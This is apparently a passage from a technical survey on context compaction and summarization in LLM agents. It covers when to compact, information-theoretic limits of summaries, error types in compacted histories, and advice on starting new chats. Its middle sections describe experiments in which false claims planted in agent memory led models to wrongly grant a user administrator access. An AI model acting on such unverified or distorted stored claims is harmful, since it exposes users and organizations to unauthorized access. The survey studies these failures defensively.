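Cim and colleagues also summarized each text ten times and found that the summaries varied more in content and length as the input got longer. They propose splitting the history into blocks of about 4,000 tokens, summarizing the blocks in parallel and joining the results. This makes the total length easier to control and takes less time than producing the same amount of summary in a single long call.

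### What saved work is worth without a summary

Chen and colleagues also ran the executor with no summary. On coding tasks, it got the original request and the repository as the first run had left it at the cut, which amounts to a full reset without a handoff note. In another condition, the executor started from the untouched repository. Web searches leave nothing in the environment, so without a summary the executor had only the question. The rows with a summary show averages over the twelve compactors.

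| What the executor starts with | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: the untouched repository | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: the saved repository | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: the saved repository and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: the question | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: the question and a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

The first row also shows that the action limit was tight. When the executor was allowed three quarters as many actions as an earlier successful run had taken, it solved fewer than half of a set of tasks that it had previously solved three times out of three.

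Across all the coding tasks, saved work alone was enough in 66% of cases, and adding a summary raised this to 74%. For search, the figures were 16% and 43%. A reset therefore does much less harm when the old session has written its progress to files.

This also explains most of the opposite trends. At the earliest cut, only 30% of the coding runs had edited a file, compared with 88% at the latest. After compaction, the executor finished 87% of tasks when an edit was already in place and 53% when there was none. By the latest cut there was often little left to do, and 41% of the successful runs finished within two actions. The summary then mainly had to supply what the files didn't show, such as which approaches had failed and what remained to be done.

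In a search task, the candidates the agent has ruled out and the evidence it has found exist only in the context, so a later cut puts more of this work at risk and leaves fewer actions to recover it. Between the first and last cuts, the score fell by about 18 points with a summary and about 20 without one. Summaries added 26 or 27 points at every cut, so the decline seems to come from having more work to recover with fewer actions, rather than from worse summaries of longer histories. Within each type of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success.

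An agent doing research could save its findings to a file as it goes. A search task should then behave more like a coding task after a reset, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

At the earliest cut in the coding tasks, the summary seems to add nothing. But each cut used a different set of about 32 tasks, and the scores for saved work alone have a standard error of eight or nine points, so the dip to 58.1% at the middle cut may well be chance. The choice of compactor also matters. When Opus 5 wrote the summaries, the executor scored 72.7%, 80.6% and 90.6%, higher than with saved work alone at all three cuts.

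These results probably overstate how much a reset helps a user whose session has gone wrong, because the saved work in the experiment came from runs that went on to succeed. Someone who resets an agent because it has been making mistakes may hand the new session a repository that contains those mistakes. A fairer test would take failed runs, cut them after the first wrong edit, and compare a reset with a summary. It would also include a condition that restores the files to an earlier version.

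### When to compact

A low threshold keeps the context short but interrupts the work more often, and each compaction may lose information. Cim and colleagues measured the delay with two open models that stopped work while they wrote each summary. With a threshold of 16,000 tokens, the models compacted 15 times and spent 51% and 62% of the total running time on it. At 96,000 tokens, they compacted twice and spent 9% and 15%.

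A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose correct answer was the Medusa mushroom. A badly timed summary removed four facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed the morel instead.

Their alternative, SelfCompact, lets the model decide when to compress its history. At regular intervals, the program adds a checklist to the context and asks the model whether to compress or continue. According to the checklist, the model should compress when it has finished a sub-task or is close to an answer, but not when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. The model has to support its choice with exact quotations from the history. If it chooses to continue, the program deletes the checklist and the reply from the context. If it chooses to compress, the same model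 writes a summary and continues from that and the original question.

Li and colleagues compared this with simpler policies that acted whenever the history filled 30% of the context window. They used 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the approximate cost per question.

| Policy | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
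| Keep everything | 36.6% ($0.13) | 53.7% ($0.19) | 48.9% ($0.25) |
| Delete everything except the question | 38.2% ($0.03) | 57.5% ($0.04) | 52.1% ($0.09) |
| Keep only the last three turns | 41.2% ($0.04) | 59.6% ($0.06) | 55.4% ($0.10) |
| Summarize at the threshold | 41.5% ($0.05) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 54.7% ($0.14) |
| Summarize when the model chooses | 46.4% ($0.07) | 63.9% ($0.08) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

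(The paper prints 54.6% for MiniMax with everything kept, but the three benchmark scores average 53.7%.)

SelfCompact was the most accurate policy for all three models, beating the next best by about four or five points. It cost much less than keeping the full history, but for two of the models it cost more than summarizing at a fixed threshold. SelfCompact depended on its checklist. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarize whenever it liked without one, it averaged 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and they suggest that frontier models may recognize when to summarize without a checklist.

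Even deleting everything except the question did slightly better than keeping everything, although the agent lost all its findings. Part of the gain may come from having another attempt, because an agent that keeps everything has to stop when its window is full, while one that deletes its history can start the search again. The result therefore doesn't prove that the old context was harmful. Keeping the last three turns did about as well as summarizing at the same threshold, without the extra model call.

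Li and colleagues tracked Qwen3-4B's answers to competition mathematics problems over 12 rounds of fixed-interval summaries. The model changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,486 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1,009 times. Skipping every summary that came when the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real agent can follow that rule, because it requires the answer key, but the difference gives an idea of how much bad timing reduces accuracy. The paper's largest gain over no compaction, 18.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B, is harder to interpret because the compacting runs used about 93,000 tokens per question and the others about 16,000, so the model also had far more tokens to reason with.

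The test of Bud ContextCompact isolates the effect of compaction better, because the two versions of the agent differed only in that setting. Qwen3.8-27B attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks twice with compaction and twice without, in a window of about 49,000 tokens. VG and PS paired the sessions with and without compaction. In 102 pairs, at least one session was long enough to trigger compaction. Among these, the agent solved the task in 54 sessions with compaction and 42 without (53% against 41%, $p = 0.043$). In the 98 shorter pairs, it solved the task in 45 sessions with compaction enabled and 44 without.

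In 102 of the 200 sessions without compaction, the model's reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the context window. The conversation alone outgrew the window in only two. Compaction shortened the history, which left more room for reasoning. The total number of tokens was almost the same in both versions, but the model solved more tasks with compaction, so it used about 13% fewer tokens per solved task.

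Besides the company's interest in this result, the way the experiment was extended is a reason for caution. After the first 60 tasks, the difference on long sessions had a $p$-value of 0.057. VG and PS then added 40 tasks and combined the results. Extending an experiment after it narrowly misses significance makes a chance finding more likely. The added tasks showed a similar gain, but it was far from significant by itself.

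The advantage also disappeared when sessions were limited to 60 turns or 45 minutes. The agent then solved 59 of 120 tasks with compaction and 63 without, because the median summary took 161 seconds. In a smaller comparison of thresholds, compacting at 24,000 tokens did better than compacting at 48,000, but none of the differences was significant. Sessions rarely reached the 48,000-token threshold before they ended.

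Smaller models may benefit more because long contexts affect them more. Using an earlier version of the software, VG and PS had a 1.2-billion-parameter model answer questions about recorded agent sessions. It got 17.6% right with the full history and 33.5% with a compacted one. The much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no detectable difference.

### What a short summary cannot contain

Compaction can lose information even when it is perfectly timed. Tirmazi and colleagues study an agent that must write its summary before it knows the next question, then answer from the summary alone. They show that this is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science, in which Alice knows the history and sends one message to Bob, who must use only that message to answer a question Alice doesn't know. The shortest summary that keeps the error rate below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest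 message that would let Bob do the same.

If two histories require different answers, their summaries must also differ. A summary of $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ forms. Suppose an agent has checked 1,000 files for an outdated function. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of affected files, so the agent needs a summary of at least 1,000 bits to answer correctly about every file. With fewer bits, two different sets would share a summary, and for at least one of them the agent would give a wrong answer about some file.

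For a list of $N$ items drawn from $|U|$ possible ones, the minimum is

$$\log_2 \binom{|U|}{N} \ge N \log_2 \frac{|U|}{N}$$

bits. Tirmazi and colleagues apply this to an agent that has recorded which software packages a project uses. Later, the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. To answer correctly for every possible list, the summary needs about as much space as the original record.

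These limits concern information, and a model's summary may fall far short of them. The results for 1,000 files would fit in 125 bytes, but probably not in 125 characters of English. Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real system comes by giving Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 web addresses. They stated in the prompt that every later question would be about whether a certain address had been on the list. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote summaries of roughly 1,800 characters that described the kinds of addresses but were not enough to identify the individual ones.

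It then got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong in three runs, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it got 2% wrong. At the same size as the summaries, a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this kind of question, would get about a third wrong, and the best possible encoding would get about a quarter wrong. The summaries were therefore both too short for accurate answers and poorly suited to the task. The test covers one service and an unusually demanding kind of question, and Tirmazi and colleagues don't claim that ordinary agent work suffers losses on this scale.

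The proof assumes the agent can't look anything up. An agent that has saved the list to a file can search the file, so its summary needs only the file's location. Similarly, in the coding results, the repository held much of what the summary left out.

### When the lost item is an instruction

Any reasonable length limit leaves room in a summary for a five-word instruction like "Do not edit the tests," so if the summary omits it, the summarizing model made a mistake. The omission is hard to notice because the shortened context contains no sign that the user set the rule.

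Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both protected the most important instruction, the original task, by keeping it outside the summary. Their scores therefore don't measure the danger in the main.py example, where compaction can drop the request itself. A rule that the user adds halfway through a job isn't protected this way, because it is part of the history that the model summarizes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol examine the failed runs, and it found that in about a quarter of them the summary had changed or lost a goal, restriction or condition for success that was not in the original task text.

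A standing rule is safer in the system prompt, which the agent sends with every call. A user who can't edit the system prompt can repeat the rule after each compaction, or put it in the original request if the agent keeps that request word for word. After a full reset, they have to supply the rule again in the new request or the handoff note.

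## Whether summaries carry errors forward

A summary that preserves every instruction can still pass an old mistake on to the new context, and it can add a new one. Suppose an agent has been working on the bridge captions from the earlier example, and after compaction its context contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." The true year is 1923. The error could have got there in four ways:

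| How the error got into the summary | What the history contained |
|---|---|
| The summary faithfully repeats a false statement | A reply that gave the year as 1932, which nobody questioned |
| A guess becomes a settled fact | "The scan is blurred, but the year may be 1932" |
| A correction disappears and the error stays | A reply that gave 1932, then the user's answer: "No, 1923" |
| The summarizer invents something | Only the right year, 1923 |

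The model that continues from the summary reads the same sentence in all four cases. The blurred scan, the user's "No" and the correct year are gone, so nothing in the context counts against 1932. Later steps won't expose the error either, because they build on the summary. A plan for a centenary in 2032, for example, is consistent with a bridge that opened in 1932. The model can catch the mistake only if something outside the summary contradicts it, such as the original notes in a file, a search result or a fact from its training.

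### Six kinds of error in CompAct-Bench

Most of the evidence concerns errors the summarizer itself makes. In CompAct-Bench, an agent finished 56.7% of its tasks after compaction. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol look for errors in three stages. It first read the task and the history and listed what the agent needed to know to continue, about 28 items per task. It then compared each summary with the list, without seeing how the run ended. Finally, it recorded what the agent did next, without seeing the summary. The researchers reviewed a subset of the labels by hand.

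The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Each error that made it harder to continue was given one or more of six labels. The table shows how often each label occurred in failed runs. These runs either ended early, usually with a wrong answer, or used up their allowed actions.

| Error | What it means | Ended early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or piece of evidence is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% |
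| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Premature commitment | An open hypothesis appears as a settled conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Lost resolution | A question that the agent had settled is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Progress or state loss | The record of finished or remaining work is wrong | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or restriction is missing or different | 25.4% | 24.3% |
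| Any of the six | | 92.5% | 85.8% |

Premature commitment was the most common error in runs that ended early. In one search, an agent had to find a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, it found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which was formed by such a merger in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and with its full history the agent kept searching and found the right school 31 actions later. One summary presented Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and another described the name as Latin. In both cases the new run did a quick check and submitted the wrong school after two actions.

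The difference between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks. Every percentage for runs that ended early corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 67, which suggests there were only 67 such runs, compared with roughly 970 that ran out of actions. With samples of that size, a gap of 10.7 points would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The runs are also not independent, because each task has twelve summaries. The school question and one other search probably account for 21 of the 67 runs.

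The table also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs had the same errors. The strongest link in the failed runs was that agents redid finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission. Premature commitment raised the rate of acting on an unconfirmed hypothesis by only 5.2 points, compared with 10.5 points for constraint distortion.

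A summary can also keep a fact but omit the conclusion the agent drew from it. In another search, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue, noticed that it had eight authors when the question required seven, and rejected it. All twelve summaries recorded the eight authors. Three also recorded that this ruled the article out, a fourth just noted the mismatch, and all four runs succeeded. The other eight summaries left the article open as a candidate. Three of those runs succeeded after 22 to 36 actions, and five used all 39 actions while rechecking the article. Chen and colleagues chose these cases because they show the mechanism clearly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

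### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, traced three failures in detail:

- An agent was looking for a certain person and had three candidates: Tom, whom it had partly verified, and Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian. The right answer was Tom, and the agent never returned to him.
- A user wanted an agent to remove calls to a function from a.py and keep them in b.py. The summary told it to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so and the tests failed.
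- An agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent searched for the wrong man.

The first is an omission, the second a distortion and the third both. Omissions made up roughly 90% of the failures they found. This agrees with CompAct-Bench, where missing items were more than four times as common as distorted ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding conversations. Of 269 user requirements still in force when the agent compacted its history, a model judged that the next summary contradicted only 3. The others were either intact or missing.

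An omission is hard to find by comparing a summary with its source, because every summary omits most of the source. What matters is whether the agent will need the missing part. Slipstream gets evidence about this by letting the agent carry on while another call writes the summary:

1. When the history reaches a threshold, a model starts summarizing it. The agent continues to work with the full history.
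2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web searches and 3.7 in coding tasks.
3. A judge, by default the same model, compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent relied on and supports the same plan.
4. If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps in full. Otherwise, a model first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

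In Tom's case, an agent with the full history would have kept verifying Tom, and the judge could have seen that he was missing from the summary.

A few steps are usually enough to reveal a bad summary. In web searches, 97% of the first deviations caused by compaction errors came at the first step and all of them by the second. In coding tasks, 60% came at the first step and 88% by the third. The method can't repair errors that appear only after the agent has switched to the summary.

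Slipstream was 2.6 to 8.8 points more accurate on coding tasks and 1.3 to 4.6 points more accurate on search tasks than an agent that stopped to write each summary and always used it. It also ran 11 to 40% faster. Writing the summary in parallel without a judge hardly changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check. The judge rejected 5.4 to 8.5% of the coding summaries, but one run can include several compactions. With five compactions and a rejection rate of 7%, about 30% of runs would have at least one repair.

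The search gains are less certain. The scores are consistent with a sample of 150 questions and, if so, the smallest gain would be two questions. Chen, Pan and colleagues tested only two open models, with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and made them compact coding histories at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Larger models that compact less often may gain less.

### Plans that the summarizer adds

A model may invent content when it writes a summary, because the prompt often asks for decisions and next steps as well as a record of events. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found such requests in 21 of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. The paper also analyzed 667 summaries that one of these systems, OpenClaw, produced while an agent worked with simulated apps. A classifier searched the tool outputs and the previous summary for the source of each entry. It found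 no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of to-do items.

An entry without a source may still be true. Plans rarely come from tool outputs, and the classifier also treated an entry as unsupported if it only restated the user's original request. The failed runs are more worrying, because in 29 of 35 the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs, 3 contradicted them and only 4 had support. Min and Chen don't give the same breakdown for successful runs, so agents may follow unsupported entries just as often in those.

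In one failed run, the user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including some the friend hadn't asked for. The user's original wording was still in the agent's context, because OpenClaw keeps the first message in full. So an agent can follow an error in a summary even when the correct instruction is still in its context.

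Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four unsupported items, because the summarizer kept writing new ones. A to-do item also disappears when the agent has done it, so the drop doesn't mean that summaries correct their own errors.

### Errors already in the history

The figures so far mostly leave out errors that a faithful summary repeats. CompAct-Bench didn't count an unverified belief as an error if the agent already held it before compaction and the summary carried it over with the same confidence. Its histories also came only from successful runs, so they probably contained few damaging mistakes.

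Slipstream's check can't find inherited errors either. If the history gives the bridge's opening year as 1932, the agent working from that history will use 1932 in its next steps, and a summary with the same wrong year will pass. The judge might reject a summary that corrected the year, because it would not match those steps.

CompAct-Bench includes an inherited mistake in the school search. The question mentioned only a town with a history going back to the later 19th century, but the agent added "gold rush town" to its search terms early on. All twelve summaries repeated this as if it were part of the task. One of the new runs then rejected Emmanuel College partly because Warrnambool was not a gold-rush town, and turned to another wrong school that was in one. The original question, which didn't mention gold, was in context throughout. But the agent had also searched for goldfields with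 its full history, so the summaries didn't create this problem.

Inherited errors did little harm in two other searches. In one, the agent had spent about thirty rounds on the wrong journalist, and all twelve summaries recorded her as the working candidate. Every new run dropped her early. In the other, spam pages had supplied a false name for a yacht. All twelve summaries kept the name but labeled it unverified, and no run submitted it, although each had only three actions left. The summaries presented both errors as unconfirmed.

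Experiments with planted claims support the same conclusion. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a model to turn conversations into stored facts for later sessions. Like compaction, this replaces a conversation with shorter text written by a model. The conversation included a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, when she had only viewing rights. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact in all ten trials, while a control system that saved the original words never did.

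An agent then used the stored text to decide what Alice could access. When Kwon stated as fact, directly in the prompt, that she was an administrator, five models wrongly granted access in 81% of cases. When the text said she was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24 and 40% for the other three. Rewriting a guess as a fact can therefore lead an agent to act on a claim it would otherwise have doubted.

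Kwon also tested corrections. When the user withdrew Alice's rights later in the same session, both products stored the new status in all four test sessions, and the agent granted nothing it shouldn't have. When the withdrawal happened outside the session, both kept the old claim all four times because the summarizer never received the correction. The test was small, and even eight independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 30%. The scenarios were also short and constructed by a single author.

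Made-up numbers can illustrate how much a dropped correction could matter. Suppose an error survives a summary with probability 0.9 and its correction with probability 0.7, independently. The share of summaries that contain the error without the correction is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.7) = 27\%.$$

Even without assuming independence, these two probabilities put the share between 20% and 30%. Repeated compaction has a larger effect. If the same probabilities apply each time and lost text never returns, the share after $n$ summaries is $0.9^n(1 - 0.7^n)$, which is 41% after two and 48% after three. A good summarizer can avoid this by writing only the corrected version, as mem0 and LangMem did.

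### False numbers in a chain of rewrites

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) provides related evidence from a chain of four agents that analyzed company accounts. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer edited it. Each agent saw only the text from the agent before it. After the first stage, a program planted 346 wrong numbers, for instance by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40%.

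GPT-4o, reading without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final version. A wrong cost figure is easier to question in a list of numbers than in a sentence about supply problems. Some of the drop may also come from errors that were no longer in the text. In a second experiment with no checks, 92.2% of the planted numbers were still present after the analyst's stage, 65.9% after the writer's and 60.7% at the end.

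Singh and Pawar then added a program that checked the numbers. With one check at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived; with a check after every handoff, 16.2% did. They attribute the difference to timing, but the handoff checks could also pass corrections to the next agent, while the end check could only report a problem. An end check followed by another round of corrections would presumably have done better than the end check alone. But when the handoff checks caught an error, the next agent left out the wrong number without putting in the right one about a third of the time. Reports were also rated less internally consistent with the handoff checks, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 with the end check.

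Errors could be either more or less persistent in a summary than in this chain. The analyst and the writer were supposed to produce something new from the figures, so one wrong number could lead to others. A summarizer is supposed to preserve what it reads, so it may keep more of the true statements and more of the false ones. A compacted agent also usually keeps the original task and can reopen files, whereas the later agents in the chain had no sources. Nothing in the researcher's text corrected the planted numbers, while a real conversation may include the user's objection. The survival rates therefore don't transfer to compaction, but checking a claim before rewriting it makes sense in both settings.

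To test compaction directly, researchers could plant a false claim in an agent's history, with and without a later correction, and have a model summarize that history. They would then measure whether the claim survived, whether the summary still presented it as doubtful, and whether the agent acted on it. To separate the effect of the summary from that of the error, they would also need to run the agent with the full history and with a summary of the same history without the false claim.

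### Safeguards

No single safeguard covers all four ways in which an error can enter a summary.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marking claims as verified or tentative | Guesses turning into facts | The label may be wrong, or the next model may ignore it |
| Quoting the user's messages word for word | Lost or reworded requests and corrections | The model's own errors stay if the rest of the summary repeats them |
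| Summarizing only the user's messages | Repetition of the model's earlier errors | The agent loses its findings and progress, and the summarizer can still invent things |
| Checking claims before compaction | Repetition of false statements | The summarizer can add new errors afterwards |
| Checking the summary after compaction | Inventions, distortions and some omissions | Errors already in the history pass the check |

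Marking a claim as uncertain helps only if the mark survives summarization. *FACTWASH* (2026) calls a rewrite "factwashing" when it keeps a claim but removes the signs that it was uncertain. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of recording uncertainty, bracketed remarks and labeled fields for source and certainty. A model compressed 60 claims in each format, along with unrelated notes. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the uncertainty survived in 30.3% of cases with labeled fields and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. The compression was extreme, reducing eight notes to 25 or 12 words, so an ordinary summary should lose less.

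Even if a mark of uncertainty survives the summary, the next model may still disregard it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's flat statement about Alice reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28 and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but it also made the agents refer every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct. Agents consistently made the right decision when they could compare the memory with a reliable staff directory. A useful mark therefore names a source the agent can check, as in "year from a blurred scan; see notes.txt".

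Quoting the user's messages in a summary adds relatively little length in most agent runs, because tool outputs take up far more space. It preserves rules such as "Do not edit the tests" and corrections such as "No, 1923". For a message like "No, the other one", the summary also has to quote the part of the reply that the message refers to.

Summarizing only the user's messages gives the summarizer none of the model's errors to repeat. Khalid and colleagues' resets use this method. It suits a chat in which the user has supplied all the important information, but not an agent whose findings are in the tool outputs. A compromise for agents is to include those outputs but leave out the model's comments on them. In ordinary chats, leaving out the model's replies may be overly cautious, since Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of those replies often worked as well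 as or better than the full history.

Checking before compaction is the only safeguard in the table that directly addresses false statements the summarizer would otherwise repeat faithfully. The sources are still in context then, and the claims are still specific enough to test. Verifying every claim would take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the ones that later work depends on. Like other verifier calls, the check works best with an outside source.

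A check after compaction can look for errors that the summarizer added. Besides Slipstream's method, Min and Chen tested a check that deletes summary entries with no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. With this check, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But because the previous summary counts as a source, a false entry that passes once can pass every later check.

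To prevent this, the check could trace each entry back to the original record. *You don't need long context* (2026) recommends keeping all messages outside the context, where the agent can search them with a tool. The agent could then search for 1932 and find the user's correction, but it would need some reason to look. If the summary linked each important claim to its source message, both the agent and the checker would know where to start looking.

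## Advising users to start a new chat

Researchers and software companies often advise people using ordinary chatbots to start a new chat. Users can do this themselves, whereas they can't rewrite the compaction prompt or add a program that checks the summary.

### What researchers and developers recommend

Laban and Hayashi give users two pieces of advice. The first, "If time allows, try again," is to repeat the same information in a new conversation when the current one hasn't produced the desired result. This can help because models get lost in a conversation, and because they generate text partly at random, so a new answer may happen to be better. The second, "Consolidate before retrying," is to put all the requirements into a single instruction first. Users who don't want to do this by hand can ask the old chat, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and take the reply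 to a new conversation.

The high scores for consolidated prompts support the second recommendation, but Laban and Hayashi did not test prompts that a model wrote during a failing conversation.

Makers of coding assistants give the most specific advice on when to restart. Anthropic tells Claude Code users who have corrected the model more than twice on the same issue to clear the history and write a more specific prompt that includes what they have learned. Anthropic says this "almost always" works better than continuing, but gives no figures. A milder option is the rewind command, which restores the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point. It tracks only the changes Claude made with its file-editing tools, so it can't restore a file Claude deleted with a shell command.

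IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for the coding assistant Bob, lists signs of trouble including repeated suggestions, tool use that no longer matches the request, and corrections that help once before the problem returns. IBM warns that a strict corrective prompt may only mask the problem for an exchange or two, because the false statement is still in the history that Bob rereads. Its "reliable fix" is to start a new task, Bob's term for a new session.

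One precise correction is still worth trying first. Morosini and colleagues cite earlier research in which models could often fix an error when someone told them where it was. "The total in the third row is wrong" is therefore more likely to work than "that's still not right". Anthropic's limit of two corrections seems to be a rule of thumb.

Other companies recommend new chats mainly for changes of topic or technical problems. GitHub advises Copilot users to start one when they switch tasks or when the thread contains context that no longer applies, and adds that long threads can use more tokens. Microsoft gives similar advice for Copilot in Visual Studio. OpenAI suggests a new chat when ChatGPT is slow or unresponsive in a long conversation. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* explains how to open a new chat, edit a prompt and view other drafts, but not when to do any of these in response to a wrong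 answer.

In 2025, Anthropic told ordinary Claude users to start a new conversation for each new topic, because Claude rereads the whole history with every message. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* no longer included this advice. It recommended chat search and memory, which bring old conversations into new ones.

In February 2023, Microsoft made restarting compulsory for the chatbot in its Bing search engine after early users reported strange responses in long conversations. Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge* that it would limit users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the old context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused". Comeau's *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023) reports that Microsoft raised the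 limits to 6 and 60 four days later.

Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so the cap probably interrupted few of them. But a cap ends long conversations whether or not they have gone wrong, and it does nothing about a mistake in the first reply.

### Three ways to carry the request over

A user who starts a new chat has to decide what to carry over from the old one. Retyping the request is the cleanest method and suits short tasks. For longer tasks, some users rely on summaries. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a Hacker News commenter who regularly had the model summarize a session and then pasted the summary into a new one. The third option is to paste in the whole conversation.

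| Way of restarting | What reaches the new chat | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping the request | Whatever the user remembers to include | Missing details and corrections |
| Asking the old chat for a summary | The model's account of what the user wants | The model's assumptions may appear as the user's requirements |
| Pasting the whole transcript | Every message, including the wrong answers | The old errors can influence the new answers |

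Pasting the old transcript into a new chat mostly defeats the purpose of starting one. The model may correct the old errors more easily in a user message, as in Tsui's tests, but they can still do harm, as Cheng and colleagues' labelled drafts did. A pasted transcript is more useful for asking the model what went wrong than for continuing the work.

Summaries fail in a less obvious way. In an invented example, a user asks for help planning a birthday lunch for 20 people and mentions that their mother doesn't eat meat. The model proposes a vegan buffet on a Saturday. The user asks for something cheaper, dislikes the next few suggestions and decides to restart. Asked to consolidate everything the user has said, the model writes:

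> You want a low-cost vegan lunch for 20 people on a Saturday.

The user asked for a cheaper lunch for 20, but the model added "vegan" and "Saturday". Once the user pastes this sentence into a new chat, both become part of the user's request. The new session may then rule out cheese pizza, which is cheap and which the mother could eat, or a restaurant with a Sunday discount. The result might be no better than before, even though the context contains none of the old replies.

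Laban and Hayashi's wording asks only for what the user said, which is the right content, but a finished paragraph gives no sign of where each detail came from. A safer request separates the sources:

> List what I have told you, quoting my own words. Under a separate heading, list anything you assumed or suggested, and say which suggestions I explicitly accepted. Don't include your earlier answers.

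"Vegan" and "Saturday" should now appear under the second heading, where the user can delete them. The word "explicitly" is there because the user never objected to Saturday, which a model could take for agreement. This wording is only a suggestion. The model still writes the list with its old replies in context, so the user should compare the quotations with their own messages, especially for numbers, dates and restrictions.

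### Why a new chat may not be fresh

Even if the user carefully retypes the request, the model may also read stored information. Many products add memories from earlier chats, custom instructions and project files to new conversations. If the chatbot had saved "the user's family is vegan" during the first attempt at planning the lunch, the new chat could start with the same mistake.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT may use in its answers. ChatGPT searches past chats only when that is likely to help. Retrying a failed request in a new chat seems likely to trigger a search, since the old chat covers the same subject. Links to some sources may appear below an answer, but OpenAI notes that they may not show everything that shaped it.

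Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for organizations. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves memories during a conversation instead of summarizing it afterwards. This can help when a deadline changes, but a mistaken detail could also already be in memory when the user opens a new chat a minute later.

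When Google introduced personalization from past chats, it turned the feature on by default, according to its announcement, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. Microsoft scheduled the general release of a similar feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot for mid-September to late October 2026.

All four products also offer temporary chats, called incognito chats in Claude. People usually open these for privacy, but they can also provide a cleaner context. The table is based on the companies' help pages from August to November 2026, except for the Copilot information, which is from February. The main sources for temporary chats are OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, and material from Google and Microsoft.

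| Product | What an ordinary new chat can use | What a temporary chat leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files, connected apps | Memory, custom instructions and plugins, but only if the user chooses "Unpersonalized" |
| Claude | Memories, custom styles and personal preferences; past chats through search on paid plans | Existing memories, but not custom styles or personal preferences |
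| Gemini | Saved information and past chats, depending on the settings | Personalized responses, connected apps and Gems (customized versions of Gemini) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories, details inferred from past chats, custom instructions | All personalized information |

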